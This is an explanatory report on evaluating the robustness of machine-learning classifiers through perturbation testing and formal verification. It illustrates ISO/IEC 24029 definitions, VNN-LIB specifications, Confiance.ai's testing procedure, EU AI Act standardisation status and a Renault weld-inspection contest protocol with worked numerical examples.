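# Two-phase robustness evaluation of machine-learning models: perturbation testing followed by formal verification

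## What is a two-phase robustness evaluation?

A two-phase robustness evaluation checks whether a machine-learning model still gives the right answer when its input changes slightly. In the first phase, perturbation testing, engineers alter a sample of inputs, run the model on the altered versions and measure how much its behaviour changes. In the second phase, formal verification, they use a program to try to prove mathematically that no alteration within a stated range can change the answer. The procedure matters most where a wrong answer can hurt someone, as in driving, aviation or medical imaging. Most work on it concerns neural networks, which compute their output by passing numbers through layers of simple weighted operations.

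### Inputs and perturbations

The usual example is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023), an international standard on formal methods, treats a classifier as a mathematical function. The function takes pixel intensities, computes a probability for each class, and returns the label with the highest probability. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. Training determines how the function turns any such list into probabilities for "car", "airplane" and the other classes.

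Developers judge a trained classifier on a test set, labelled examples that they kept out of training. If it labels 96 of 100 test images correctly, its accuracy is 96%. That figure covers only those 100 images, and doesn't measure whether the classifier would correctly label a photo taken by the same camera a second later, after a cloud had moved.

A perturbation is a change to a model's input. Many perturbations are accidental. In an example from ISO/IEC, two medical scans of the same patient are never identical, because the patient moves slightly, the light in the room changes or later processing adds noise. Other perturbations are deliberate. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates corruption robustness, which concerns accidental damage to the data, from adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs that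 an attacker has crafted to cause an error.

Adding the same number to all 3,072 values in a photograph of a car makes the image brighter or darker, and that number is the perturbation's intensity. The perturbation set is all the changed versions of the image that a requirement covers. If the requirement covers every whole-number brightness shift of up to 10 levels in either direction, the set has 21 members, counting the original. A requirement about rotation gives a different set, such as ISO/IEC's example of a car image turned by any angle up to 5 degrees. A requirement can also let each of the 3,072 values change independently by up to 10 levels. This set contains all 21 images from the brightness example, provided no value runs off the end of the scale, and an enormous number of faintly speckled images. No camera would produce most of the speckled images, but an attacker could produce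 any of them.

### Local robustness

A model is locally robust at a given input if it gives the same answer on every member of the perturbation set around that input. Where distance from the original defines the set, the property has a short formula. Write x for the original input, x′ for a perturbed version and ε for the radius, the size of the set. Then the model is locally robust at x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, the class of x′ equals the class of x.

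The double bars stand for a norm, which expresses the size of a change as one number. The small ∞ means that this number is the largest change in any single value. If three pixels go from (100, 150, 200) to (103, 148, 200), the changes are 3, 2 and 0, and the norm is 3. A radius of 3 therefore allows every value to move by up to 3 at the same time, which makes the perturbation set a box centred on x. Other norms give sets of other shapes. The Euclidean norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Brightening the 32-by-32 photograph by 10 levels is a change of size 10 in the ∞ norm and about 554 in the Euclidean norm, so a radius means little unless the norm is also given.

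The formula requires only that the model's answer stay the same, even if that answer is wrong. A classifier that labels the car "airplane" across the whole box satisfies it, as does one that labels every image "car". ISO/IEC calls sameness of output stability and distinguishes it from robustness, which part 1 of the series, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), defines as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. A system can have either property without the other. For example, if noise turns ten wrong answers right and ten right answers wrong, twenty outputs change but accuracy stays the same, so the system is robust in this sense but unstable. Evaluators who want to measure both properties in one figure use robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly over their whole perturbation set.

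Local robustness also describes only one input. A proof for one photograph of a car doesn't guarantee anything about the next photograph in the test set, a drawback that ISO/IEC acknowledge in part 2. Requiring local robustness at every possible input is not a workable remedy, because only a useless classifier, one that gives every input the same label, could meet that requirement. Wang and colleagues credit this objection to Leino and colleagues, and it can be reconstructed for images. A picture that the classifier labels "car" can be turned into one that it labels "airplane" by changing one value by one level at a time. The label must switch at some step, and the images just before and just after that step differ by a single level in a single value, so neither is locally robust, even at a radius of 1.

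Global robustness, which covers the whole input domain, therefore needs a different definition, and Wang and colleagues find no agreement on one. Katz and colleagues require that the scores of any two nearby inputs differ by no more than a set tolerance. Leino and colleagues instead let the classifier decline to give a label and require that two nearby inputs never receive different labels, so inputs labeled "car" and "airplane" are separated by a region where the classifier declines. A requirement over all valid inputs is easier to write for some systems. In aircraft collision avoidance, an example from ISO/IEC, each input has its own meaning, and an engineer can state which values are possible in flight, but nobody can state in the same way which combinations of 3,072 pixel values are valid photographs. Most evaluations of image models instead test local robustness at a sample of inputs.

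### Testing and proof

A two-pixel image can show how the phases differ. Suppose a classifier labels an image "car" when 2x₁ − x₂ is zero or more, where x₁ and x₂ are the pixel values, and "airplane" otherwise. For the image (100, 150), the expression equals 50, so the label is "car". If each pixel can change by up to 10 levels in either direction, the perturbation set contains 21 × 21 = 441 images. A tester runs the classifier on a sample of them and counts how many get each label.

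A verifier, the program that carries out formal verification, works directly on the expression. Lowering x₁ by 10 reduces the value by 20, and raising x₂ by 10 reduces it by another 10, so the value cannot fall below 20 anywhere in the set. This shows that the label is "car" for all 441 images without running the classifier on any of them. In a real network, many such sums feed into one another with non-linear steps in between, which makes the bounds far harder to work out, but the aim is the same.

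Widening the radius to 17 increases the set to 1,225 images. Exactly one of them, (83, 167), makes the expression negative (−1). This image is a counterexample, a concrete perturbed input on which the required property fails, so the classifier is not locally robust at this radius. But an evaluator who draws 500 images at random from the set will miss it about two times in three, and will then record a perfect score.

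A single exception refutes a claim about every member of a set, but proving the claim by testing requires testing every member. This is feasible for 1,225 images or for the 21 brightness shifts, and exhaustive testing is a form of proof. But if each value in the 32-by-32 photograph can change by at most one level, the perturbation set has about 3³⁰⁷² members, a number with 1,466 digits, and any sample that could be run would cover a negligible fraction of them. According to Part 1 of the ISO/IEC series, the inputs in a test are unlikely to vary enough to give any guarantee of performance.

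Instead of drawing perturbations at random, testers can search for one that makes the model fail, which is called an adversarial attack. In the two-pixel example, a tester who knows the expression can find the counterexample on the first attempt by lowering x₁ and raising x₂ as far as the radius allows. Attacks on real networks commonly use the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the scores fastest. As with random testing, a successful attack supplies a counterexample but a failed one does not prove that none exists, a point Vidal and Ferry (2026) make in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. They add that attacks can fail when the scores vary irregularly from one input to the next, which makes the model look safer than it is.

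Testing is still useful because a random test estimates how often random sensor noise does harm, which we can't learn from a single counterexample. One bad image among 1,225 may not matter if such noise is the only threat, but it matters much more if someone can choose the input.

Verification may not settle whether a model is robust. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series lists three possible results: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Which results an evaluator can rely on depends on whether the verifier is sound and whether it is complete. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a proof or a counterexample.

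A programming error can easily make a verifier unsound or incomplete in the two-pixel case, where the expression can fall by up to three times the radius. If a programmer forgets the second pixel and assumes a maximum fall of twice the radius, the verifier computes 50 − 34 = 16 at radius 17 and reports a proof, although the set contains the counterexample (83, 167). This verifier is unsound, so its proofs cannot be trusted. If the programmer instead allows for a fall of four times the radius, the verifier computes 50 − 60 = −10 at radius 15 and cannot rule out a failure, although the true fall is at most 45 and the property holds. This verifier is sound but incomplete. Its correct output here is "no conclusion", which is not evidence of a defect, just as a passed test is not a proof.

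Some verifiers are both sound and complete, including exact methods for networks whose only non-linear step is to replace negative numbers with zero. However, these verifiers can take a very long time to reach an answer. Vidal and Ferry describe a large gap between the networks that verifiers can fully handle and those in actual use, except in fields such as avionics, where engineers deliberately keep the networks small.

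### Where the scheme comes from

The engineering method that combines the two phases comes from Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for industry. It started in 2021, funded by the state investment plan France 2030. Its thirteen founding members included Airbus, Renault, Thales and the research institute Inria, and nearly fifty partners took part, according to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024). The partners made their methodology public in March 2024. The programme has since ended, and the European Trustworthy AI Association, which grew out of it, now maintains and shares the results.

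In *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, Awadid and Robert set out the robustness part of the methodology as two strategies, "robustness testing by sampling and perturbation" and "robustness through formal evaluation", which evaluators can combine. They call these strategies rather than phases, so each can also be used alone, and running them in sequence is one way of combining them. They detail only the testing strategy, which starts from a requirement that sets the maximum tolerable deviation at a given intensity of perturbation. They leave formal evaluation aside because it is not always feasible. Its feasibility depends on whether the people concerned accept formal proofs as evidence, whether a verification tool exists for the type of model, and how many dimensions the data have. Awadid and Robert report trials of the testing strategy on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection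 in factories, but the results are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge from these trials how well it worked.

In 2021, ISO/IEC had already sorted the available methods into three groups in part 1 of their series, compared with Confiance.ai's two. Statistical methods measure performance on specified datasets and check it against a threshold. Formal methods determine whether a property can be proved over a whole domain. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on observation and expert judgement, and another evaluator may not be able to reproduce their results.

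The first phase of a two-phase evaluation consists of sampling and perturbation tests. Awadid and Robert use the French programme's term "empirical robustness" for what these tests measure. In the ISO/IEC scheme, most of the tests are classed as statistical methods, because the evaluator measures performance on a reference dataset, measures it again on an altered one, and calls the system robust if the drop is small enough.

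ISO/IEC also note that evaluators combine methods in practice, since each captures only one aspect of robustness. The later parts of the series follow the same division. Part 2 covers formal methods, and Part 3, a draft titled *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2025), covers statistical methods. The draft assigns formal methods to conditions that vary locally around a given input, and statistical methods to a wider exploration of the conditions a system may meet.

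## How is the robustness requirement written for each phase?

For perturbation testing, the requirement limits how far a performance measure may fall at a given perturbation intensity. Awadid and Robert call this limit the maximum tolerable deviation. For an image classifier, the requirement might read: "When every pixel value rises by 10%, accuracy on the test set must not fall by more than 2 percentage points." To check it, an evaluator needs a test set, a perturbation, an intensity, a performance measure and a tolerance. If the requirement doesn't specify all of these, two evaluators can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

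For formal verification, a requirement is a logical statement, usually about one input and its perturbation set. It has a precondition, which fixes the inputs that the statement covers, and a postcondition, which must be true of the model's output for all of them. There is no tolerance, since a single exception makes the statement false. Take the two-pixel classifier again, which labels an image "car" when 2x₁ − x₂ is zero or more. For the image (100, 150) and a radius of 10, the requirement is:

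if 90 ≤ x₁ ≤ 110 and 140 ≤ x₂ ≤ 160, then 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.

The precondition here is a set of interval constraints, which give a lower and an upper bound for each input value. A 32-by-32 colour photograph needs 3,072 intervals. If the photograph shows a car and the classifier has ten classes, the postcondition is nine comparisons, because the score for "car" must be higher than the score for every other class.

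### Writing the statement for a verifier

Many verifiers read their requirements in VNN-LIB, a text format that borrows its syntax from SMT-LIB, the common language of general-purpose logic solvers. The network itself sits in a separate file, normally in the ONNX exchange format. VNN-LIB calls the network's inputs X_0, X_1 and so on, and its outputs Y_0, Y_1 and so on. If the two-pixel classifier has one output, the value of 2x₁ − x₂, the requirement looks like this:

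```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 90.0))
(assert (<= X_0 110.0))
(assert (>= X_1 140.0))
(assert (<= X_1 160.0))
(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))
```

The last line is the opposite of what the engineer wants. The file describes a failure, and the verifier looks for values that satisfy every line at once. If it shows that there are none, it returns "unsat", for unsatisfiable, and the requirement is proved. If it returns "sat", it has found a counterexample. Someone who reads "sat" as "requirement satisfied" gets the result exactly backwards. In this case the result is "unsat", since the output never falls below 20. (The last line also counts an output of exactly zero as a failure, although the classifier would still say "car", so the file is very slightly stricter than the formula.)

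The word "Real" in the requirement makes the verifier consider every real number between the bounds, but a camera produces only whole numbers. Engineers often rescale pixels from 0–255 to 0–1 and then choose a round radius such as 0.066, which is 16.83 levels on the original scale. Over the real numbers, the output can then fall by three times 16.83, to about −0.5, so the verifier reports a counterexample. But whole-number pixels can change by at most 16 levels within that radius, so the output never falls below 2 and no image that a camera could store violates the requirement. An evaluator should therefore round a counterexample to valid pixel values and run the model on it again before reporting a defect.

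Rescaling can also cause the more dangerous mistake. If the network expects values between 0 and 1 but the engineer leaves the bounds at 90 and 110, the verifier may well prove the statement, but only for inputs the network will never receive.

Separate intervals let each pixel vary independently, so they cannot express a change in brightness. One remedy is to add a small layer in front of the network that takes only the brightness factor b as input and computes all 3,072 pixel values of the brightened photograph. The precondition is then a single interval, such as 1 ≤ b ≤ 1.1.

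A test set of 1,000 images needs 1,000 such statements, and verifiers differ in what they accept. CAISAR, an open-source platform from the French research institute CEA List, automates this work. The user writes the property once, in a language that can refer to a model and to all the examples in a dataset, and CAISAR translates it into queries for several verifiers. It can also pass properties to AIMOS, a tool that tests a model by transforming inputs and comparing the outputs. Using one specification for both phases makes it less likely that the tests and the proofs check different requirements, but it doesn't protect against a wrong specification, such as the one with the unscaled bounds.

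### A model that passes the test and violates local robustness

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. An evaluator brightens every image by multiplying each pixel value by 1.1 and capping it at 255. The brightening makes 40 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right.

| | Right after brightening | Wrong after brightening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 910 | 40 | 950 |
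| Wrong before | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 95% to 94%, which is within the 2-point tolerance, so the model passes. Yet 40 images that it had classified correctly now get a wrong label, and each of them violates local robustness for any perturbation set that includes the 10% increase. The 30 corrected images also violate it, because their labels changed too. They are rarely a concern, but they offset 30 of the 40 new errors in the accuracy figure.

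Robust accuracy does not include this subtraction, so it cannot be higher than 91% here and may well be lower. If the set contains every brightness factor from 1 to 1.1, the model could misclassify some of the 910 images at a 6% increase but classify them correctly at 10%. A test at 10% alone would miss those errors.

The tolerance still limits how many right answers the model can lose. If accuracy drops by at most 2 points, lost answers outnumber gained answers by at most 20. The model started with only 50 wrong answers, so it can gain at most 50 and therefore lose up to 70 and still pass. In general, the share of answers lost in a passing test is at most the tolerance plus the original error rate, here 2% plus 5%. The two requirements are nearly the same for a classifier with 99.9% accuracy, but for one with 70% accuracy, you can infer very little about individual inputs from a small drop.

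Conversely, proving robustness for individual images guarantees a minimum accuracy on the test set. Suppose a verifier proves, for each of the 950 correctly classified images, that the label stays the same for every brightness factor from 1 to 1.1. Those images then stay correctly classified at any factor in that range, and the other 50 can only add to the total. Accuracy on this test set therefore cannot fall below 95%, even if each image is brightened by a different factor in the range.

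The argument also works when some proofs are missing. If the verifier proves 935 of the correctly classified images, accuracy cannot fall below 93.5% anywhere in the range, so the model meets the 2-point tolerance without any testing. This guarantee requires at least 930 proofs. With fewer, the model may still pass, but the evaluator has to test it to find out.

The guarantee holds only for perturbations inside the specified set. For example, brightening an image by 10% raises a pixel value of 230 to 253, a change of 23 levels, so a proof that covers independent changes of up to 8 levels per pixel doesn't cover the brightened image. Blur and rotation also need separate evidence.

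### Four properties in the ISO/IEC standards

Keeping the same label is only one property an engineer might require. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series, on formal methods, sets out four properties: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability (ISO/IEC, 2023). Each has a criterion for deciding whether it holds.

In the draft of part 2 that went out for comment, ISO/IEC (2022) allow two kinds of question about stability, meaning sameness of output. The closed form is whether the output is stable within a fixed limit, such as the radius of 10 above. The open-ended form is how large the domain can be while the output stays stable. For the image (100, 150) and whole-number pixels, the answer is a radius of 16, since the counterexample appears at 17. A stability criterion must state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property expected, and it must apply to the whole domain, not just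 to examples drawn from it. ISO/IEC recommend it especially for decisions such as classification. They advise against it for chaotic systems, where a tiny change in the input ought to change the output, except to compare networks, which is fair only if the networks perform the same task and are checked against the same criterion on the same domain.

Sensitivity is how much the output varies when the input changes. It suits models whose output is a number. The requirement then states that, over the whole perturbation set, the output may not move by more than a stated amount or leave a stated range. AESIA (2025), the Spanish supervisory agency for AI, gives the example of an insulin pump, whose doses must stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits. ISO/IEC's draft definitions connect stability with changes that are noise and sensitivity with changes that carry information. The distinction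 affects how an engineer writes the precondition. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 when turned by 5 degrees but becomes a 9 when turned by 180 degrees, so a model that gave both images the same label would be stable but would misclassify at least one of them.

Relevance concerns how strongly each input influences the output. An engineer might want to know whether a classifier labels an image "car" because of the car or the road beneath it. As AESIA points out, two models can rely on different inputs and both be valid, so a protocol that compares them needs a way to settle disagreements, such as a vote. A human can judge whether the influential inputs are the right ones, or a program can check them against previously validated references. A relevance requirement is therefore harder to write as a formula than a bound on the output.

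Reachability applies to a model that acts repeatedly on its surroundings, with each action affecting the next input. The requirement specifies a set of states that the system must reach or avoid. For a collision-avoidance network it might read: "From every starting position in which the two aircraft are at least 5 kilometres apart, following the network's advice for 60 seconds never brings them within 150 metres of each other." The precondition describes the starting positions, and the postcondition covers every moment of the 60 seconds. Proving that one output is stable would not prove this requirement, because small errors can add up over many steps.

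### The same properties as statistical requirements

The draft of part 3, on statistical methods, dates from December 2025. The vote on it closed on 28 April 2026, but ISO's page lists it as under development. The draft restates the four properties for evaluators who have samples rather than proofs (ISO/IEC, 2025).

For stability, an evaluator can add random noise of increasing strength and watch for changes in the output, or check that rotating an image does not change its label. Sensitivity now also includes changes in the model's confidence. In one of the draft's examples, a program judges whether a text is positive or negative. The evaluator adds a positive phrase to the end of each text and checks that confidence in "positive" does not drop by more than a set amount. A rule that the output must stay the same could not express this requirement, because it concerns the direction of a change.

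ISO/IEC are more cautious about the other two properties, relevance and reachability. Each relevance analysis is valid for only one input, and people interpret the results subjectively, so generalising from them amplifies the interpreter's bias. For reachability, the evaluator tests sequences of inputs instead of independent ones, and can easily miss a rare sequence that ends in a forbidden state. The draft therefore allows statistical tests of reachability only when the model has few output dimensions and the evaluator can run enough sequences to cover the possibilities.

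A statistical requirement also needs a threshold, and the draft describes three quantities that can carry one.

| Quantity | What the evaluator measures | The model counts as robust if |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Performance in expected conditions minus performance in altered ones | the drop is below the threshold |
| Failure rate | Share of individual test cases that fail | the share is below the threshold |
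| Violation probability | Estimated chance that a perturbation breaks the property | the chance is below a critical level |

In the brightness example, a threshold on the performance drop hides the 40 lost answers, but a threshold on the failure rate can expose them. The result depends on what counts as a failure. If only lost answers count, the rate is 40 out of 950, or 4.2%. If every change of label counts, it is at least 70 out of 1,000, or 7%. The model would pass a 5% threshold under the first definition and fail it under the second, so the requirement has to define failure. Counting every change is practical because evaluators don't need to know the right answers. ISO/IEC mention this advantage for metamorphic testing, in which the evaluator changes an input in a known way and compares the outputs before and after.

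The choice of data can rule out some thresholds. ISO/IEC distinguish paired data from separate datasets. In paired data, each normal example has an altered twin that differs only in the feature under test. Separate datasets, one normal and one abnormal, can differ in size and source. An evaluator with photographs of some streets in sunshine and other streets in fog can compute a drop in accuracy, but can't count how many right answers the fog turned wrong, because no photograph has a twin.

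Violation probability comes closest to the logical statement because it concerns the perturbation set around an input. In the two-pixel example at a radius of 17, one of the 1,225 images fails, so the violation probability is about 0.08% if all the images are equally likely. The model passes at a critical level of 0.1% and fails at 0.01%, but formal verification rejects it at either level. The probability depends on how likely each image is, so the requirement has to name a probability distribution as well as a set. Estimating such small probabilities in a real network takes special sampling methods.

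The ISO/IEC draft calls for the threshold to be fixed before the assessment, based on the task, the conditions of use and existing good practice, and for the choice to be justified in writing. If the developers set no threshold at the start of the project, they must derive one during design from a baseline measurement of the model's performance. The draft recommends no values. It also requires evaluators to test each perturbation separately where possible and to test meaningful combinations. A model might tolerate a 10% brightness increase and a 5-degree rotation separately but fail when they are combined. In a logical requirement, the combination is a precondition with two intervals, one for the brightness factor and one for the angle.

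Two further families of methods in the draft have no absolute pass mark. One estimates how far an input is from changing the model's decision, and the other estimates how curved the set of outputs is. ISO/IEC advise using both only to compare models.

Statistical requirements can cover situations that local robustness cannot express. In the draft's example, a German speech recogniser is designed for equal numbers of male and female speakers, but 80% of its actual speakers are male. This shift may change the overall error rate even though no individual recording has been altered. An evaluator can set a threshold for the resulting drop in performance, whereas a requirement about perturbation sets around individual recordings would miss the problem. The draft also distinguishes in-domain robustness, such as coping with background noise in the German of Germany, from out-of-distribution robustness,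 such as coping with Austrian German, which the developers did not design the system to handle. Formal methods need a detailed specification of the expected response. Some statistical methods use the choice of data instead, which lets evaluators test for conditions that nobody knows how to express as a formula, but the clarity of the requirement then depends on how representative the dataset is.

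### Same class, bounded change or Lipschitz condition

Researchers who write requirements for verifiers also disagree about which property to prove. Casadio and colleagues, in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2022), compare several definitions that other researchers had used under the single name of robustness. Three of them, in this report's notation, with f(x) for the model's scores, are:

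- **Same class:** if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then x′ and x get the same label.
- **Bounded output change:** if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.
- **Lipschitz condition:** ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖.

The number δ is the largest change allowed in the scores. The Lipschitz constant L limits the change in the scores per unit of change in the input.

A bound on the output change guarantees the same class only if the bound is smaller than the model's margin. In the two-pixel classifier, the score 2x₁ − x₂ can change by at most three times the radius, so it satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 3 at every radius when the ∞ norm measures the input change. The score starts at 50. At a radius of 10 it can change by at most 30, so the label stays the same, but at a radius of 17 it can change by as much as 51, which is enough to change the label.

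Keeping the same class doesn't guarantee that the change in score stays within the limit either. Multiplying the score by 100 leaves every image's label the same, but it raises the largest change at a radius of 10 from 30 to 3,000, so a model that met a limit of δ = 30 now fails. A limit on raw scores is therefore meaningful only if the scale is known.

With several classes, a limit of δ on how much any score can change guarantees the same label if the gap between the two highest scores is more than 2δ. The gap has to be this large because the top score may fall by δ while another rises by δ. For example, suppose "car" has a score of 0.90, the runner-up has 0.05, and no score can move by more than 0.4. Then "car" stays at 0.50 or above and every other class stays at 0.45 or below, so the label cannot change.

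The Lipschitz condition is stronger than a bounded change at one radius. A limit of 30 at a radius of 10 would let the score change by 30 between two images that differ by a single level, while the Lipschitz condition with L = 3 limits that change to 3. Only a useless classifier can satisfy the same-class definition at every possible input. The Lipschitz condition avoids this problem, since the score 2x₁ − x₂ satisfies it for every pair of images and still separates cars from airplanes.

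Casadio and colleagues discuss a fourth definition, in which the score of the correct class must stay above a fixed value. If the scores are probabilities and the value is above one half, this guarantees that the predicted class stays the same. They argue that the choice of definition affects training as well as verification, because a training method that enforces one definition need not produce a model that meets another. "Verified robust" is therefore an incomplete result unless the report also names the property. The same-class definition is the natural choice if only the decision matters, as with a sorting machine that sends each part left or right. A bounded change is more suitable if another system uses the number itself, as with the insulin dose.

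### What regulators and certification bodies ask for

The EU AI Act requires robustness but contains no test for it. Article 15, in the original text that AESIA reproduces, obliges developers of high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to keep performance consistent throughout the system's life. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Where appropriate, the security measures must also address adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err. The article doesn't specify a perturbation, intensity, radius or tolerance. The instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but the paragraph that requires this doesn't mention robustness.

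These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

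European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the technical detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one published for this purpose in the EU's Official Journal, its system is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had finished only one standard for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, according to the European Parliament timeline.

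The robustness standard also appears to have changed its number. In December 2025 AESIA expected it to be prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and Robustness". By July 2026 the Luxembourg government's data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed prEN 18229-2 as "Transparency". The German standards institute DIN still gives the old title in its entry for that document, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), but the abstract describes requirements for transparency. On 4 August 2026 DIN opened separate projects for part 4, on accuracy, and part 5, on robustness, with part 5 planned as EN 18229-5. Engineers who are waiting for prEN 18229-2 so that they can prepare for Article 15 are therefore probably waiting for the wrong document, and the right one is at an early stage.

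In the meantime, AESIA's guideline offers practical, non-binding advice, which the agency plans to revise to take account of the Omnibus. It proposes a cycle of six steps: set the robustness requirements and their metrics, plan experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, the provider returns to whichever step needs correcting. The experiments can be statistical, formal, empirical or a mixture. AESIA also asks providers of high-risk systems to verify both local and global robustness, as far as the model's type, purpose and risks require. This is demanding because researchers have not agreed on a definition of global robustness.

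One of the guideline's examples is a system that classifies reports of wrongdoing as true or false. The evaluators take equal numbers of true and false reports, replace 5% of the words at random and study how the classifications change. This specifies the perturbation and its intensity, but a complete testing requirement would also need a tolerance for changed classifications. AESIA regards labelling a true report as false as especially serious, because nobody would then follow up the complaint. An engineer could therefore write a requirement that allows no true report to change to "false" and sets a looser limit on changes from false to true.

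The guideline uses the word "formal" more broadly than the term "formal verification" does. For the same system, AESIA gives the name "formal method" to a procedure in which evaluators build a second classifier from word frequencies and compare its predictions with those of the AI system. The comparison can reveal disagreements, but only on the reports that the evaluators feed in. It does not prove that the system is robust for every report within a 5% change of wording. The guideline also defines "verification" broadly, as confirming by objective evidence that a system meets its specified requirements. A provider can say that it has verified a model in this sense without having proved anything about a perturbation set.

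In aviation, the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have jointly drafted ED-324/ARP6983, a process standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use machine learning. It governs how applicants set requirements and gather evidence for them, so the applicant still chooses the property and perturbation set and must defend that choice to the certification authority. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency treats the stability of the trained model and its robustness in adverse conditions as separate objectives. An applicant could write the stability objective as a requirement that small fluctuations, such as sensor noise, leave the predicted class unchanged or change the output by no more than a set amount. The applicant would need further requirements for rare or extreme conditions far from any recorded input.

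## How is a model tested by sampling and perturbation?

In the Confiance.ai procedure, as Awadid and Robert describe it, a machine-learning engineer starts from a requirement that sets the maximum tolerable deviation at a given intensity. The engineer then works through five steps:

1. Gather the details of the test: the task (such as image classification), the type of data (such as photographs) and the type of perturbation (such as a change in brightness).
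2. Choose a tool that can handle that combination.
3. Apply the perturbation to the test set, run the model on the altered inputs and measure its performance.
4. Compare the result with the model's nominal behaviour, meaning its performance on the unaltered test set.
5. Decide what to do next. If the deviation is within the tolerance, the model meets the requirement. If it is slightly over, lower the intensity and repeat steps 3 and 4 until it is within the tolerance. If it is far over, stop and report the result.

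Awadid and Robert don't define "slightly" or "far", so the engineer has to draw that line.

Their industrial results are confidential, but Confiance AI used one of the programme's problems in a public contest in 2025, the *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*. Entrants were asked to build a classifier that takes a photograph of a weld from a Renault production line and returns "OK", "KO" (defective) or "unknown". The organisers published their test protocol, which shows what the steps involve in practice.

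### Which perturbations to apply

Most perturbations imitate something that can physically happen to the data.

| Perturbation | What the program does to an image | Physical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds a random amount, usually small, to every value | Electrical noise in the sensor |
| Poisson noise | Adds random variation that depends on brightness | Light arriving as separate photons |
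| Motion blur | Averages each pixel with its neighbours along a line | Vibration or movement of the camera |
| Defocus blur | Averages each pixel with those around it | A lens out of focus |
| Lost pixels, lines or columns | Replaces values with a constant, such as zero | Sensor failure |
| Brightness or contrast change | Shifts or stretches all the values | Changes in lighting or exposure |
| Rotation, translation or scaling | Moves or resizes the contents of the frame | A camera or part out of position, or at a different distance |
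| Compression or codec error | Coarsens or corrupts blocks of the image | Storage or transmission |

Engineers normally use Poisson noise to model the arrival of light, although Awadid and Robert label it "thermally-induced". A pixel that should receive 100 photons will typically count within 10% of that number, while one that should receive 10,000 will typically be within 1%. Poisson noise is therefore a good test for dim scenes. Testing how an overheating sensor affects the model would require a different noise function.

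Other kinds of data need their own perturbations. ISO/IEC mention power-line noise in heart recordings, background noise in speech and the gradual degradation of connected sensors. For text, *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) uses synonyms, typing errors, contractions and punctuation changes, with the number of edits per sentence as the intensity. Missing data appear as dead pixels in an image or gaps in a series of sensor readings. Most models can't accept a gap, so another program usually fills it first, and the test then measures the filling method as well as the model.

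The engineer also has to decide how large each perturbation should be. For the welds, the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* lists the conditions in which the system must work: brightness between 60 and 140 lumens, rotation of up to 10 degrees either way, and a shift of up to 5 millimetres, or about 100 pixels. Outside these limits the classifier must output "unknown", and a human operator checks the weld. The list includes blur from production-line vibration but gives no limit for it.

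The contest's tests don't match these conditions. According to Confiance AI's *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, the organisers rotated images by up to 30 degrees, three times the stated limit, but shifted them by at most 20 pixels, a fifth of the stated limit. A classifier may therefore lose marks for correctly answering "unknown" at 25 degrees but none for failing at a shift of 60 pixels, which the production line can produce. For blur and brightness, the organisers set the limit at the point where the human eye can no longer see the weld. Expecting a correct answer beyond that point would be unreasonable, but an engineer can't use the limit to determine how much blur the line causes.

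### Which tool and which measure

The Confiance.ai tools overlap. One applies noise, blur and dead pixels to images and can also add noise to time series. Another runs a fixed collection of image corruptions and records how far accuracy drops as each corruption gets stronger. A third, Chiru, displays the effects of noise and blur in a graphical interface, but users have to write code to connect it to their model. A fourth runs adversarial attacks using an open-source library from IBM.

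The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of tool. In the contest data, only 500 of 22,851 photographs show a defective weld. A program that always answers "OK" is right on 97.8% of them, and blurring, darkening or rotating the images doesn't lower its accuracy. By that measure it would be perfectly robust, although it would miss every defective weld. The organisers instead used the F-score, which combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. They checked that a program that always answers "OK" gets a very low total score.

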